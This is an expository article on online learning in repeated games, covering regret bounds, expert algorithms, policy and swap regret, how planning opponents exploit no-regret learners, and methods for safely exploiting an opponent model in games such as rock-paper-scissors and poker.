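### Choosing between opponent models

Low regret relative to fixed actions guarantees a player no more than breaking even against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because every fixed action only breaks even against that opponent. A player who recognised the cycle would win every round.

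The agent can do better by giving weights to experts instead of actions. An expert is any rule that recommends an action each round, and it can contain a model of the opponent. One expert might count the opponent's moves, another look for cycles, and a third assume that the opponent reasons at level 2. The agent picks an expert at random according to the weights, follows its recommendation, and then lowers each expert's weight according to what that expert's own recommendation would have lost.

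The same proof applies because it doesn't depend on what the N options are. With 1,000 experts and 1,000 rounds, the limit on regret is 58.8, or 117.5 when payoffs run from −1 to +1. If one of the experts recognises the cycle, the agent's expected total payoff over the 1,000 rounds is at least 882. With a million experts, the limit of 117.5 rises only to 166, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, and the expected total payoff is still at least 834.

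An agent that sees only the loss of the action it chose can use EXP4, which combines expert advice with the loss estimates of EXP3. Its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2KT ln N), where K is the number of actions and N the number of experts. The bound again depends on N only through its logarithm, because the agent can use one observed loss to evaluate every expert that recommended that action.

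The agent doesn't need a grain of truth, because it will do nearly as well as its best expert even if every expert's model of the opponent is wrong. But it depends on the designer to supply at least one useful expert.

Adding more experts can't remove this dependence on the designer's choices. A reader of Steinhardt's 2014 essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, pointed out that an agent with no idea what to expect would have to include every possible predictor. A rock-paper-scissors game of T rounds has 3^T possible sequences of recommendations. With one expert for each, the limit on regret is 0.74 a round, which is useless because choosing uniformly at random loses only 0.5 a round on average. The designer still has to decide which ideas about the opponent to consider, just as a Bayesian does when choosing a prior.

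The resemblance is closer if the experts start with different weights. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) gives a bound for this case that replaces the logarithm of the number of experts with the KL divergence from the starting weights. For an expert that starts with a share q of the total weight, this divergence is ln(1/q). If an expert starts with half the weight, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many other experts there are.

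This allows infinitely many experts. Steinhardt used a similar idea to argue that a frequentist can compete with every computer program at once by penalising programs with long descriptions. If a 100-bit program starts with a share of 2^(−100), an agent with a suitable learning rate will have an average loss per round at most 0.059 higher than that program's over 10,000 rounds. But the agent would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never halt, so the result holds only in principle.

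### When the weight update is Bayes' rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in reply to Steinhardt's essay that whenever a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. Multiplicative weights has an exact Bayesian explanation in one case.

Suppose each expert gives probabilities for the opponent's next move, and its loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the actual move. With a learning rate of 1, the algorithm multiplies the expert's weight by exp(ln q), which is q. This is Bayes' theorem, with the starting weights as the prior.

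Bayesian updating has a guarantee that holds against any adversary, even if none of the agent's models is correct. If the agent predicts with the weighted average of its models, its total log loss exceeds that of the best model by at most ln N, where N is the number of models. With 1,000 models, the excess is at most 6.9 for the whole game, however long it lasts. This is because the agent's probability for the entire sequence of moves is an average over the models, so it is at least 1/N times the best model's probability.

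But the guarantee covers the accuracy of the agent's predictions, not its payoff. Against the earlier opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, an agent using Bayes' theorem comes to favour the 45% hypothesis over the 90% one, so it shows tails and loses about 200 over 1,000 rounds. If the agent instead treats the hypotheses as two experts and weights them by the payoffs of the actions they recommend, the 90% expert recommends heads and earns 200 on average, so the agent expects to earn at least 163.

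With losses like these, exp(−η × loss) isn't the probability of anything, and the learning rate is usually far below 1. Seldin includes another way to interpret the weights. At each point, they are the probabilities that minimise

η × (average past loss of the experts) + (KL divergence from the starting weights).

The agent moves towards experts that have done well, but incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A low learning rate gives past losses less weight relative to that penalty.

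Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, found a more thoroughly Bayesian method with a similar guarantee. Their agent has a prior over the payoffs that the adversary will give each action in future rounds. In each round, it does the following:

1. Add up what each action would have earned so far.
2. Draw imaginary payoffs for all the remaining rounds from the prior.
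3. Choose the action with the highest total, counting both real and imaginary payoffs.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, because the agent chooses each action with the probability that it will be the best over the whole game. Suppose heads has earned 20 more than tails and, under the prior, each payoff is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 900 rounds left, the agent shows heads with probability 0.68. With 100 rounds left, the probability is 0.92, because the same lead is harder to overturn.

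Terenin and Negrea split the agent's regret into the regret it would expect if its prior were true and the extra regret that arises because the real adversary differs from the prior. With N actions and a bell-curve prior like this one, both parts grow no faster than √(T ln N). The agent therefore has low regret against every adversary, including those its prior describes badly.

This gives Yudkowsky's view some support, but the prior is unusual. Under it, all actions have the same expected future payoff, and past payoffs give no information about later ones. An agent with this prior that maximised its expected payoff would be indifferent between heads and tails in every round. The guarantee depends on choosing actions at random according to their chance of being best in hindsight. So there is a Bayesian way to derive a good algorithm, but the derivation starts from the aim of low regret and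 doesn't require the agent to believe its prior.

### Steinhardt and Stucchio on online learning

In a 2014 essay, Steinhardt treats these results as the best answer to the claim that frequentist methods need strong assumptions. The results come from online learning, in which an agent makes a series of predictions or decisions and learns the result of each before making the next. Steinhardt's example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but can see which horses other people back. After enough races, the bettor will do almost as well as the best of those people, even if there are a billion of them and their choices are related in complicated ways.

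With a billion people, the bettor needs about 1,040 races to guarantee an expected regret below 0.1 per race, on a scale where the best and worst results differ by 1. Getting below 0.01 takes about 104,000 races. The guarantee assumes remarkably little, but it is useful only when there are many rounds or a loose limit on regret is good enough.

The blogger Chris Stucchio objected that the adversarial bandit is a problem in game theory, not statistics. A statistician uses data to estimate an unknown probability distribution, but here an opponent sets the payouts, so there is no distribution to estimate. In his view, Steinhardt had counted everything that isn't Bayesian as frequentist, which would make solving the equations for a wave a frequentist method too.

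Stucchio explained EXP3 as a way to reduce the value of the opponent's knowledge. If an enemy has broken a navy's code and reads an order to attack a particular ship, it will send destroyers to protect that ship. An order to pick a ship at random doesn't reveal which one to protect. Like Yudkowsky, though, Stucchio found it odd to assume that an opponent could predict everything about the agent except its random numbers. Stucchio also doubted that the adversarial model fits most practical problems. For example, people may stop clicking on an advertisement because fashions change, not to spite the advertiser.

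The history supports Stucchio's classification. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, researchers first proposed the adversarial bandit for playing an unknown game against an opponent. But a bound that holds for every sequence of losses also holds when fashions change and nobody is hostile, so Steinhardt can use it for prediction problems that have no opponent. In a predictable world, though, an agent that relies on such a bound may learn more slowly than one that assumes the world is predictable.

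## What is lost when the adversary's reactions are not modelled

Regret compares an agent's performance with that of the best fixed action, holding the adversary's moves constant. If the adversary reacts to the agent, the agent can have no regret and still do badly.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier. It gets 104 if it always defects (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99) and 300 if it always cooperates. Yet the defector has no regret, because its opponent cooperated once and then defected 99 times, and constant cooperation against those moves would have earned only 3. The cooperator has a regret of 200, because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500.

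Multiplicative weights learns to defect here because defecting scores higher than cooperating against either move, so every round shifts weight towards it. Over 100 rounds, the algorithm scores about 135 on average. Its regret is about 15, well within its guaranteed limit of 29, but it scores less than half of what a constant cooperator would.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure for opponents that react. Let ℓ(t; a₁, …, aₜ) be the agent's loss in round t if it has chosen actions a₁ to aₜ so far. Then

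policy regret = agent's total loss − min over a of [ sum over t of ℓ(t; a, a, …, a) ].

The second term is the loss the agent would have incurred by choosing a in every round, with the adversary reacting to those choices. Measured in payoffs, the defector's policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196, and the cooperator's is 0.

Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve low ordinary regret by deliberately provoking the adversary. If some action makes the adversary respond so harshly that every alternative loses just as much, an agent that keeps choosing that action has almost no regret, but it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

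An agent can't always keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give an example with an adversary that remembers only the agent's last two actions. In a slightly altered version, the agent gets 0.5 for repeating the action it chose in the last two rounds and 0.9 for departing from it, but it gets 0 in any round after its last two actions differed. A departure therefore brings in 0.9 over two rounds instead of 1, and the agent does best by never changing. But its ordinary regret is then 0.4 a round, since the other action would have earned 0.9 each time. (The published version pays 1 for a departure. An agent that switches every two rounds then averages 0.5 with no regret of either kind, so the payoff has to be a little lower for the conflict to hold.)

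The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use algorithms such as multiplicative weights, which change their probabilities slowly. Such an opponent barely reacts to the agent's last few moves, so the agent loses little by ignoring the reaction. But the result applies only to changes in those last few moves, and not to opponents like tit-for-tat, which react at once.

### An adversary that never forgives the first move

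No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues proved this with an adversary that reacts only to the agent's first move. The adversary picks one action, y, that the agent has some chance of choosing in round 1. If the agent chooses y in that round, every action loses 1 in every later round; otherwise, no action ever loses anything.

Let p be the probability that the agent starts with y. Its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). A player who always chose a different action would have lost nothing, so the agent's policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. With three actions, the agent must start with at least one of them with probability one third or more, so the adversary can force a policy regret of at least 333 over 1,000 rounds. The agent's ordinary regret is 0, because all actions lose the same amount in any round.

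Private randomness doesn't help, because the adversary only needs to know the probabilities for the first move. Learning doesn't help either, because the agent's mistake is already permanent by the time it has any evidence. A Bayesian agent can avoid the trap only if its prior already makes y look dangerous, much as the agent facing a possibly grim opponent could decide in advance not to defect.

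This adversary is artificial, but Arora and colleagues also describe one that defeats EXP3, the algorithm for agents that see only their own losses. In each round, this second adversary copies EXP3's calculations to find the probability that it will choose each action, then sets that action's loss equal to the probability. EXP3 divides each loss it incurs by the probability of the chosen action, so it always records a loss of exactly 1. It therefore reduces the weights of its most frequent actions most often, and its probabilities drift towards equality.

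With three actions, the agent loses at least a third of a point a round on average, or 333 over 1,000 rounds. Suppose it had always played rock instead. The adversary would still calculate what EXP3 would do given the same results, and EXP3's probability of playing rock would steadily fall. The loss from playing rock would shrink towards zero, totalling only about 15 with the usual learning rate. EXP3's policy regret is therefore about 318, even though its ordinary regret stays within the guaranteed limit of 81.

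### Holding each action for a block of rounds

An agent can do better if the adversary has a limited memory, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. The agent repeats one action throughout each block, then gives its learning algorithm the block's average loss as if it were the loss from a single round.

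This works because, after the first m rounds of a block, the adversary reacts just as it would if the agent had always played the current action. Tit-for-tat has m = 1, so only the first round of each block is misleading. In a block of 100 rounds, defection earns at most 5 + 99 = 104 and cooperation earns at least 0 + 297 = 297, so the agent now learns to cooperate.

If the learning algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T rounds is at most

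τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each counting for τ rounds. The second allows for m misleading rounds in each block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm makes fewer decisions and so learns more slowly. For EXP3, R(J) grows like √J, so the best block length is proportional to T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret that grows like T^(2/3).

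Over a million rounds against tit-for-tat, using blocks of 100 limits the agent's average policy regret to about 0.13 points a round. The agent therefore earns at least about 2.87 a round, compared with 1 for constant defection. Over 100 rounds, the limit is too loose to rule out the agent earning less than a constant defector. Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that when an agent sees only its own losses, policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds is unavoidable in the worst case, so a better algorithm couldn't improve the growth rate in that setting.

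The agent doesn't need to know m to use this method, but the guarantee holds only if the adversary's reactions depend on nothing earlier than the last m moves. This is an assumption about how the adversary decides. It is much weaker than a full opponent model, since it allows any reaction to those moves, but it can still be wrong.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, argue that it is often too strict, because an early move can affect an opponent for much longer than the opponent's own memory. For example, an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It remembers only one round, but once the agent defects, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then leads it to defect in every round after that. It behaves the same as the grim opponent,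 and no block is long enough for the effect of the agent's defection to wear off.

Liu and colleagues propose a broader and more realistic measure, which compares the agent with strategies that can react and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have high ordinary regret but low regret on this measure. Keeping the new measure low still requires assumptions about the opponent. No algorithm can do it without restrictions on the players' memories and on how much the comparison strategies change, and one of their algorithms also needs opponents whose strategies change slowly.

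### Games with many situations

Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma face the same choice every round. In a Markov game, the players' choices also determine which situation, or state, they face next. For example, a defender of a computer network may have to act differently depending on which machines an attacker already controls. The players go through a series of episodes, and in each one the agent uses a policy that specifies its action for every state and step.

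Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study adversaries that react to the agent's policies in recent episodes. They find three obstacles to low policy regret:

- If the adversary can remember every earlier policy, it can punish the first one forever, as before.
- If its memory is limited but its way of reacting can change from one episode to the next, the number of episodes the agent needs can grow exponentially with their length.
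- If it always reacts in the same way but can respond arbitrarily to each policy, the agent may have to try every policy. With two actions, three states and ten steps, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, policies that don't randomise.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora remove the third obstacle by assuming that the adversary is consistent, which means it must respond in the same way to any two of the agent's policies at a step and state where they prescribe the same action. If the adversary also reacts only to the current policy, the agent in the example has to learn only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 responses, one for each combination of step, state and action. The agent's policy regret grows like √T, but the algorithm's computation still requires a search through all the policies.

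They argue that an opponent pursuing its own interests would behave consistently. This seems too strong, because a good response in one state can depend on what the agent will do later. For example, an attacker who picks a route based on where the defender will be two steps later isn't consistent.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T result to agents that can't see the state directly. The adversary may remember everything, as long as the influence of old policies fades quickly enough. A change in the agent's policy that looks small to the adversary must also cause only a small change in its response. This condition allows many cautious or imperfect opponents, but it excludes a perfect best-responder even in matching pennies, where it switches from always showing one side to always showing the other as the agent's probability of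 heads passes one half.

### How a planning opponent exploits a learner

Opponents can benefit from an agent's learning by punishing the agent, or by leading it into a habit and then exploiting it.

Researchers compare what an opponent gains by planning ahead against a learning agent with its Stackelberg value, the most it could get in a single round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy and letting the agent choose a best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get close to its Stackelberg value against any low-regret learner by playing that strategy until the learner adapts. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, and the opponent can't get noticeably more. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, planning ahead gives an opponent no noticeable advantage over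 a low-regret agent.

Deng and colleagues found that, outside zero-sum games, an opponent can do better against a learner that has three or more actions and favours whichever has done best so far. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 both do this. The payoffs in a version of their example are as follows, with the opponent's listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
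| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play down while the learner plays right. But if the opponent commits to playing down more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, which gives the opponent −2. If the opponent plays down half the time or less, it can't average more than 0. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, the opponent can play up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far.

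1. While the opponent plays up, the learner plays left. After 500 rounds, left would have earned a total of 50, middle −500 and right 0.
2. When the opponent switches to down, left loses 1 a round. The learner stays with it for another 50 rounds, until its total falls to 0.
3. The learner then plays right. Middle would now earn 1 a round, but its total starts at −450 and doesn't catch up until the game ends. The opponent gets 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 altogether.

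The learner's total is 0. Playing middle or right in every round would also have earned 0, and playing left in every round would have earned −450, so the learner has no regret. But it played right 450 times while the opponent was playing down, and it would have earned 450 more by playing middle in those rounds.

Multiplicative weights switches more gradually, with much the same result. To plan this, the opponent only has to keep the learner's running totals, which are enough to predict what the learner will do, so it doesn't need a recursive model. An agent that avoids modelling its opponent can therefore be very easy for that opponent to model.

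Mark Braverman and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in markets. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), a seller repeatedly offers an item to a buyer who relies on how well each bid has done in the past. The seller can take nearly everything the items are worth to the buyer by choosing when to charge for each bid. If an item is worth 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, no fixed price earns more than 0.5 a round, but manipulating the buyer can earn almost 0.75.

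### What swap regret repairs

The learner in the table could protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. Where ordinary regret considers one fixed action, swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action, such as "middle whenever the agent played right, and no change otherwise". In payoffs,

swap regret = max over replacement rules s of [ sum over t of (payoff of s(aₜ) − payoff of aₜ) ],

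where aₜ is the agent's action in round t, and the opponent's moves stay as they were. The learner's swap regret is 450. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how this defeats the two-phase plan. The agent keeps a separate record of how each alternative would have done in the rounds when it played Right. That record is empty when the agent first switches to Right, so Middle's bad results from the first half don't count against it. Middle immediately looks better, so the agent soon switches to Middle and the opponent gets −2.

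The protection works in every two-player game of this kind. If an agent has low swap regret, each action it plays often must be close to a best response to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. The opponent's Stackelberg value is, by definition, the most it can get when the agent best-responds to its strategy. Averaging over the agent's actions gives the same limit for the whole game. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can exploit it.

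Keeping swap regret low can take a long time to give an agent useful protection. Hartline describes a game in which the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0 but its average payoff can reach r/ε, where r is the agent's average swap regret and ε is a small payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01, the opponent can still average 0.5 a round against an agent whose average swap regret is only 0.005.

Swap regret doesn't solve the problem with tit-for-tat either. The defector's swap regret is also 0, because replacing defection with cooperation would have lowered its payoff against the moves that tit-for-tat actually made. Both measures leave out the moves that tit-for-tat would have made in response to cooperation.

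Recent work shows that adapting quickly isn't enough to protect a learning agent from exploitation. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a game in which the agent uses online gradient descent, adjusting its action probabilities a little after each round in the direction that would have increased its payoff. The opponent waits until the agent has settled on one action, switches to another, and repeats this in a cycle. This earns the opponent 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

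The standard protection also fails when players have limited budgets, and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) provides a different algorithm for that case. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies one opponent facing several learners at once.

Computational difficulty gives the agent only a little protection. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no fast method can find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game, unless every problem in NP also has a fast solution. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that such plans are hard to find partly because each move changes the learner's later responses as well as the current payoff. But an opponent can exploit a learner without the best plan, as the one that earned 900 did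 by switching just once, halfway through the game.

### When every action has the same worst case

An agent without probabilities for what its adversary will do may plan for the worst case, but this gives no guidance if one possible world is equally disastrous whatever the agent does. A reader of Steinhardt's 2012 essay raised this objection, and Steinhardt agreed. He thought that the problem might be avoidable within a frequentist approach, but that building an AI would most likely require Bayesian ideas somewhere.

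Suppose a guard has to choose between a gate and a wall, and the attacker may already be inside.

| Guard's payoff | Attack at the gate | Attack at the wall | Attacker already inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the gate | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Guard the wall | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Both actions have a worst case of 0. If guarding the wall yielded 0.01 when the attacker was inside, a planner using worst-case reasoning would choose it for that 0.01 and risk losing 7 if the attack came at the gate.

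Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each action with the best one in the same world. If the attacker is already inside, both choices have zero regret, so that world doesn't affect the decision. Guarding the gate falls short of the best action by at most 1, when the attack comes at the wall, while guarding the wall can fall short by 7. The guard should therefore choose the gate, and adding the extra 0.01 doesn't change this.

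But minimax regret also has a weakness, since adding an option the guard won't choose can change which of the others it recommends. Suppose the guard could also set a trap by the wall, with payoffs of −3, 14 and 0. Guarding the gate could now fall short of the best option by as much as 11, guarding the wall by 10 and setting the trap by 12. The recommendation changes from the gate to the wall, although the payoffs for both are the same as before.

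The guard could instead leave out the hopeless world and plan for the worst of the others. Guarding the gate then guarantees 3, compared with 2 for the wall. More generally, an agent can plan for the worst case within a chosen set of adversaries, or within a set of probability distributions over what they might do. This is often sensible, because there is no point in preparing for a situation that no action can improve. But it is harder to justify leaving out a world that is merely very bad, and the guarantee does not cover anything left out.

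### How much caution slows learning

An agent that prepares for the worst may also learn too little from good evidence. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) measures this loss for an agent that has to decide which of two equally likely states is true. The agent sees n signals, each of which points to the true state with the same unknown probability π, which ranges from one half (useless signals) to 1 (perfect signals).

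An agent that maximised its worst-case payoff would plan for the signals being useless and ignore them all. Che, Li and Luo therefore use minimax regret. They define regret as the squared difference between the agent's belief and that of an "oracle" who sees the same signals and knows π. An imaginary adversary, called Nature, picks π to maximise the expected regret.

With one signal, the agent should assign probability 3/4 to the state the signal indicates. The oracle's probability would be 1 if the signal is perfect and 1/2 if it is useless, so the agent is off by 1/4 either way. With many signals, Nature does best by making them useless (π = 1/2) with probability 0.524 and otherwise barely informative, with π about 1/2 + 0.8/√n, or 0.508 for 10,000 signals. Because Nature makes the signals weaker as their number grows, the agent's worst-case regret never falls to zero.

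Real data can be more helpful than this. If π has a fixed value above one half, the cautious agent eventually learns the truth, but its squared error falls only as exp(−C√n), where C is about 3.2 × (2π − 1), while the oracle's falls exponentially in n. Once the errors are small, the oracle needs about twice as many signals to square its error (for example, from one in a thousand to one in a million), and the cautious agent needs about four times as many. With enough data, the cautious agent always treats the evidence as weaker than it is.

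Even this result requires Nature to choose π before the signals arrive. Che and colleagues note that if Nature could choose π afterwards, to suit the signals, the worst-case regret would be the same for any number of signals, so more data wouldn't improve the agent's guarantee.

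## Combining an opponent model with a worst-case guarantee

An agent can act on a prediction and still limit its loss if the prediction is wrong. Suppose an agent's model predicts that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. Always playing paper should then earn 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. But if the opponent always plays scissors, the agent loses 1 a round.

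A simple compromise is to play paper with probability λ and otherwise choose uniformly at random. This multiplies both the gain and the possible loss by λ. With λ at 0.2, the agent gains 0.05 a round if the model is right and loses at most 0.2 if it is wrong. The possible loss is four times the gain whatever λ is. An agent that assumes the worst whenever its model is wrong should therefore deviate from uniform play only if the model is at least 80% likely to be right.

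In matching pennies, no strategy offers a better trade-off than this kind of mixture. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures how far the agent's payoff falls short of what it could have earned by predicting the opponent correctly. If this shortfall is at most 1 − λ when the agent's belief is right, then its worst case when the belief is wrong is at least 1 + λ.

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can do better than the simple mixture by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. It then earns 1/6 a round against the modelled opponent and loses at most 1/3 a round against any other. The possible loss is now only twice the gain, so the gamble is worthwhile if the model is more than two thirds likely to be right. The agent leaves out scissors, which does badly against the modelled opponent, and keeps some rock in case the opponent plays scissors.

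### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, gave a general method for finding such strategies. The agent imagines an opponent that follows the model m with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the agent most. In a zero-sum game, the agent's equilibrium strategy against this opponent solves

max over x of [ p × E(x, m) + (1 − p) × min over y of E(x, y) ].

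The first term rewards the agent for exploiting the model, and the second penalises the agent for being exploitable. Johanson and colleagues call the solution a restricted Nash response. This solution takes three forms in the rock-paper-scissors example.

| Probability p | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the model is right | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
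| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the restricted Nash response. If one did, it would have a higher total in the formula, so the restricted Nash response wouldn't have been the solution.

The agent can compute this response with any program that solves the original game, after adding a hidden random event that decides whether the opponent must follow the model. In a simplified version of two-player poker with 6.45 billion game states, this took less than a day on one computer. Against some poker programs, lowering p slightly removed most of the exploitability but little of the gain. The resulting strategies also lost far less than pure best responses did against opponents they weren't built for.

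The designer still needs a model of the opponent's whole strategy, including situations that rarely arise. Johanson and colleagues typically built theirs from 5 million observed hands and assumed that the opponent would call in any situation they hadn't seen. The designer must also choose p. If the opponent has changed more than p allows for, the agent's loss is still limited, but the agent may have done better with its minimax strategy.

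*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) replaces this choice with a loss budget. The agent tracks how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation, and changes its model only when a frequency clearly differs from equilibrium play. Even then, it assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It computes restricted responses for several values of p, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against each, and plays one only if that amount is within the budget.

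This check doesn't use the opponent model, so a mistaken model can reduce the agent's gain but can't make the agent exceed the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the checked strategy had an exploitability of 0.15 chips a hand, compared with 2.04 for a simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response with the same model and p. But the check requires an exact search of the whole game, which is impossible in full-size poker.

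The budget also applies to each hand separately, so an agent allowed to lose 0.15 chips a hand can lose 150 over 1,000 hands. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a similar limit for an agent that is still exploring. Every strategy the agent plays, including those it tries only to learn about the opponent, must have a worst-case expected payoff no more than a fixed amount below its starting guarantee.

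When the players' interests aren't completely opposed, an agent may want to set its confidence in a prediction separately from its tolerance for risk. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a method that takes both as inputs, so an agent can be confident in a prediction and still limit how much it risks by relying on it.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

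Limiting the agent's risk separately in each round still lets small losses add up. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without letting its expected total fall below what minimax play guarantees. The agent risks only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that this requires the opponent to have "gift" strategies, which do worse than the value of the game against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies.

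The agent keeps a tally, k, which starts at 0. After each round, it sets

new k = k + E(agent's strategy, opponent's actual move) − V.

It may then play any strategy with an exploitability of at most k. One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms picks whichever of these strategies does best against the opponent model. Another waits to play a full best response until the tally is at least as large as that response's exploitability.

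In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the opponent cannot make gifts, because each of its moves has an expected payoff of 0 against uniform play, the agent's only equilibrium strategy. The tally therefore stays at 0, and the agent can never start exploiting its opponent, even one that always plays rock.

Suppose, however, that the opponent can also miss its turn, which loses the round. One missed turn raises the tally to 1, so the agent can risk playing paper. If the opponent plays rock, the tally rises to 2. If it plays scissors, the tally falls to 0 and the agent returns to uniform play. Uniform play would have kept the point from the missed turn, but the agent's expected total is still 0, the amount that minimax play guarantees.

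The tally counts expected payoffs because actual winnings may be due to luck. For example, an agent might choose uniformly at random in round 1 and then, only if it wins, risk its winnings by playing paper in round 2. It wins round 1 a third of the time, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always plays scissors in round 2, the agent's expected total is −1/3, although it never risked more than it had won.

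*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) uses a similar tally but adds a small allowance each round. In rock-paper-scissors, the allowance is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The agent's total expected loss can never exceed the sum of these allowances, which is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. If its model is right, its gains are added to the tally, which soon becomes large enough for the agent to play its best response every time.

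An agent could also use multiplicative weights to choose between the random player and the model's recommendations. Its expected loss over 1,000 rounds is then at most 37.2, by the formula given earlier. This limit is looser, but the method also guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as the model would have done, whereas McCracken and Bowling proved only that their agent is safe.

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that even an agent that sees only its own results can keep its expected loss relative to a chosen safe strategy below a constant, however long the game lasts, while its regret against every fixed strategy grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The safe strategy must give every action some probability, as uniform play does in rock-paper-scissors. Accepting a small, fixed loss therefore lets an agent exploit opponents that it could not exploit if it accepted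 no loss.

These guarantees don't depend on the opponent model, but the agent must know the rules and payoffs of the game. To tally the opponent's mistakes, it must also see enough of the play to recognise them. In poker, a bad bet may look sensible until the cards are shown. The algorithms that Jeary and Turrini describe assume that the agent sees the opponent's cards after each hand. They count only the mistakes that can be proved from the observed play, and assume that the opponent would have played perfectly everywhere else.

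Ganzfried and Sandholm's method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for a game as large as no-limit poker, with its roughly 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst-case payoff of whatever approximate strategy the agent has. The agent can still exploit the opponent's mistakes, but its guarantee is no better than that strategy's worst-case payoff.

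### Best responses to a target class

When the opponent reacts to the agent's earlier moves, as tit-for-tat does, the agent needs more than a tally. It has to learn how the opponent reacts and plan several rounds ahead. In 2004, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three requirements for such an agent. Against opponents in a chosen target class, it should earn nearly as much as a best response would. Against a copy of itself, it should do about as well as in a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Against any other opponent, it should get at least close to its minimax payoff.

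Their first algorithm targeted opponents with fixed action probabilities, and in 2005 they extended the approach to opponents with limited memory. Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone published another algorithm for limited-memory opponents in 2010. It requires only an upper limit on the length of the opponent's memory.

An agent can learn about an opponent that reacts to recent rounds by recording what it does after each recent history. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last round, so in the prisoner's dilemma there are four histories. The agent estimates the probability of cooperation after each one and then plans as it would in any environment with four states. But each extra round of memory multiplies the number of histories by four, so there are about a million for an opponent that remembers ten rounds.

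The agent also needs a rule for when to abandon its model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it could play paper until its losses exceed its wins by 20, then switch to playing uniformly at random. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected loss is at most 0.02 a round against any opponent. If its model is right, the chance of ever falling 20 behind is about one in a million. The rule protects only the minimax payoff, so an opponent could still let the agent build a lead of 200 and then win it all back.

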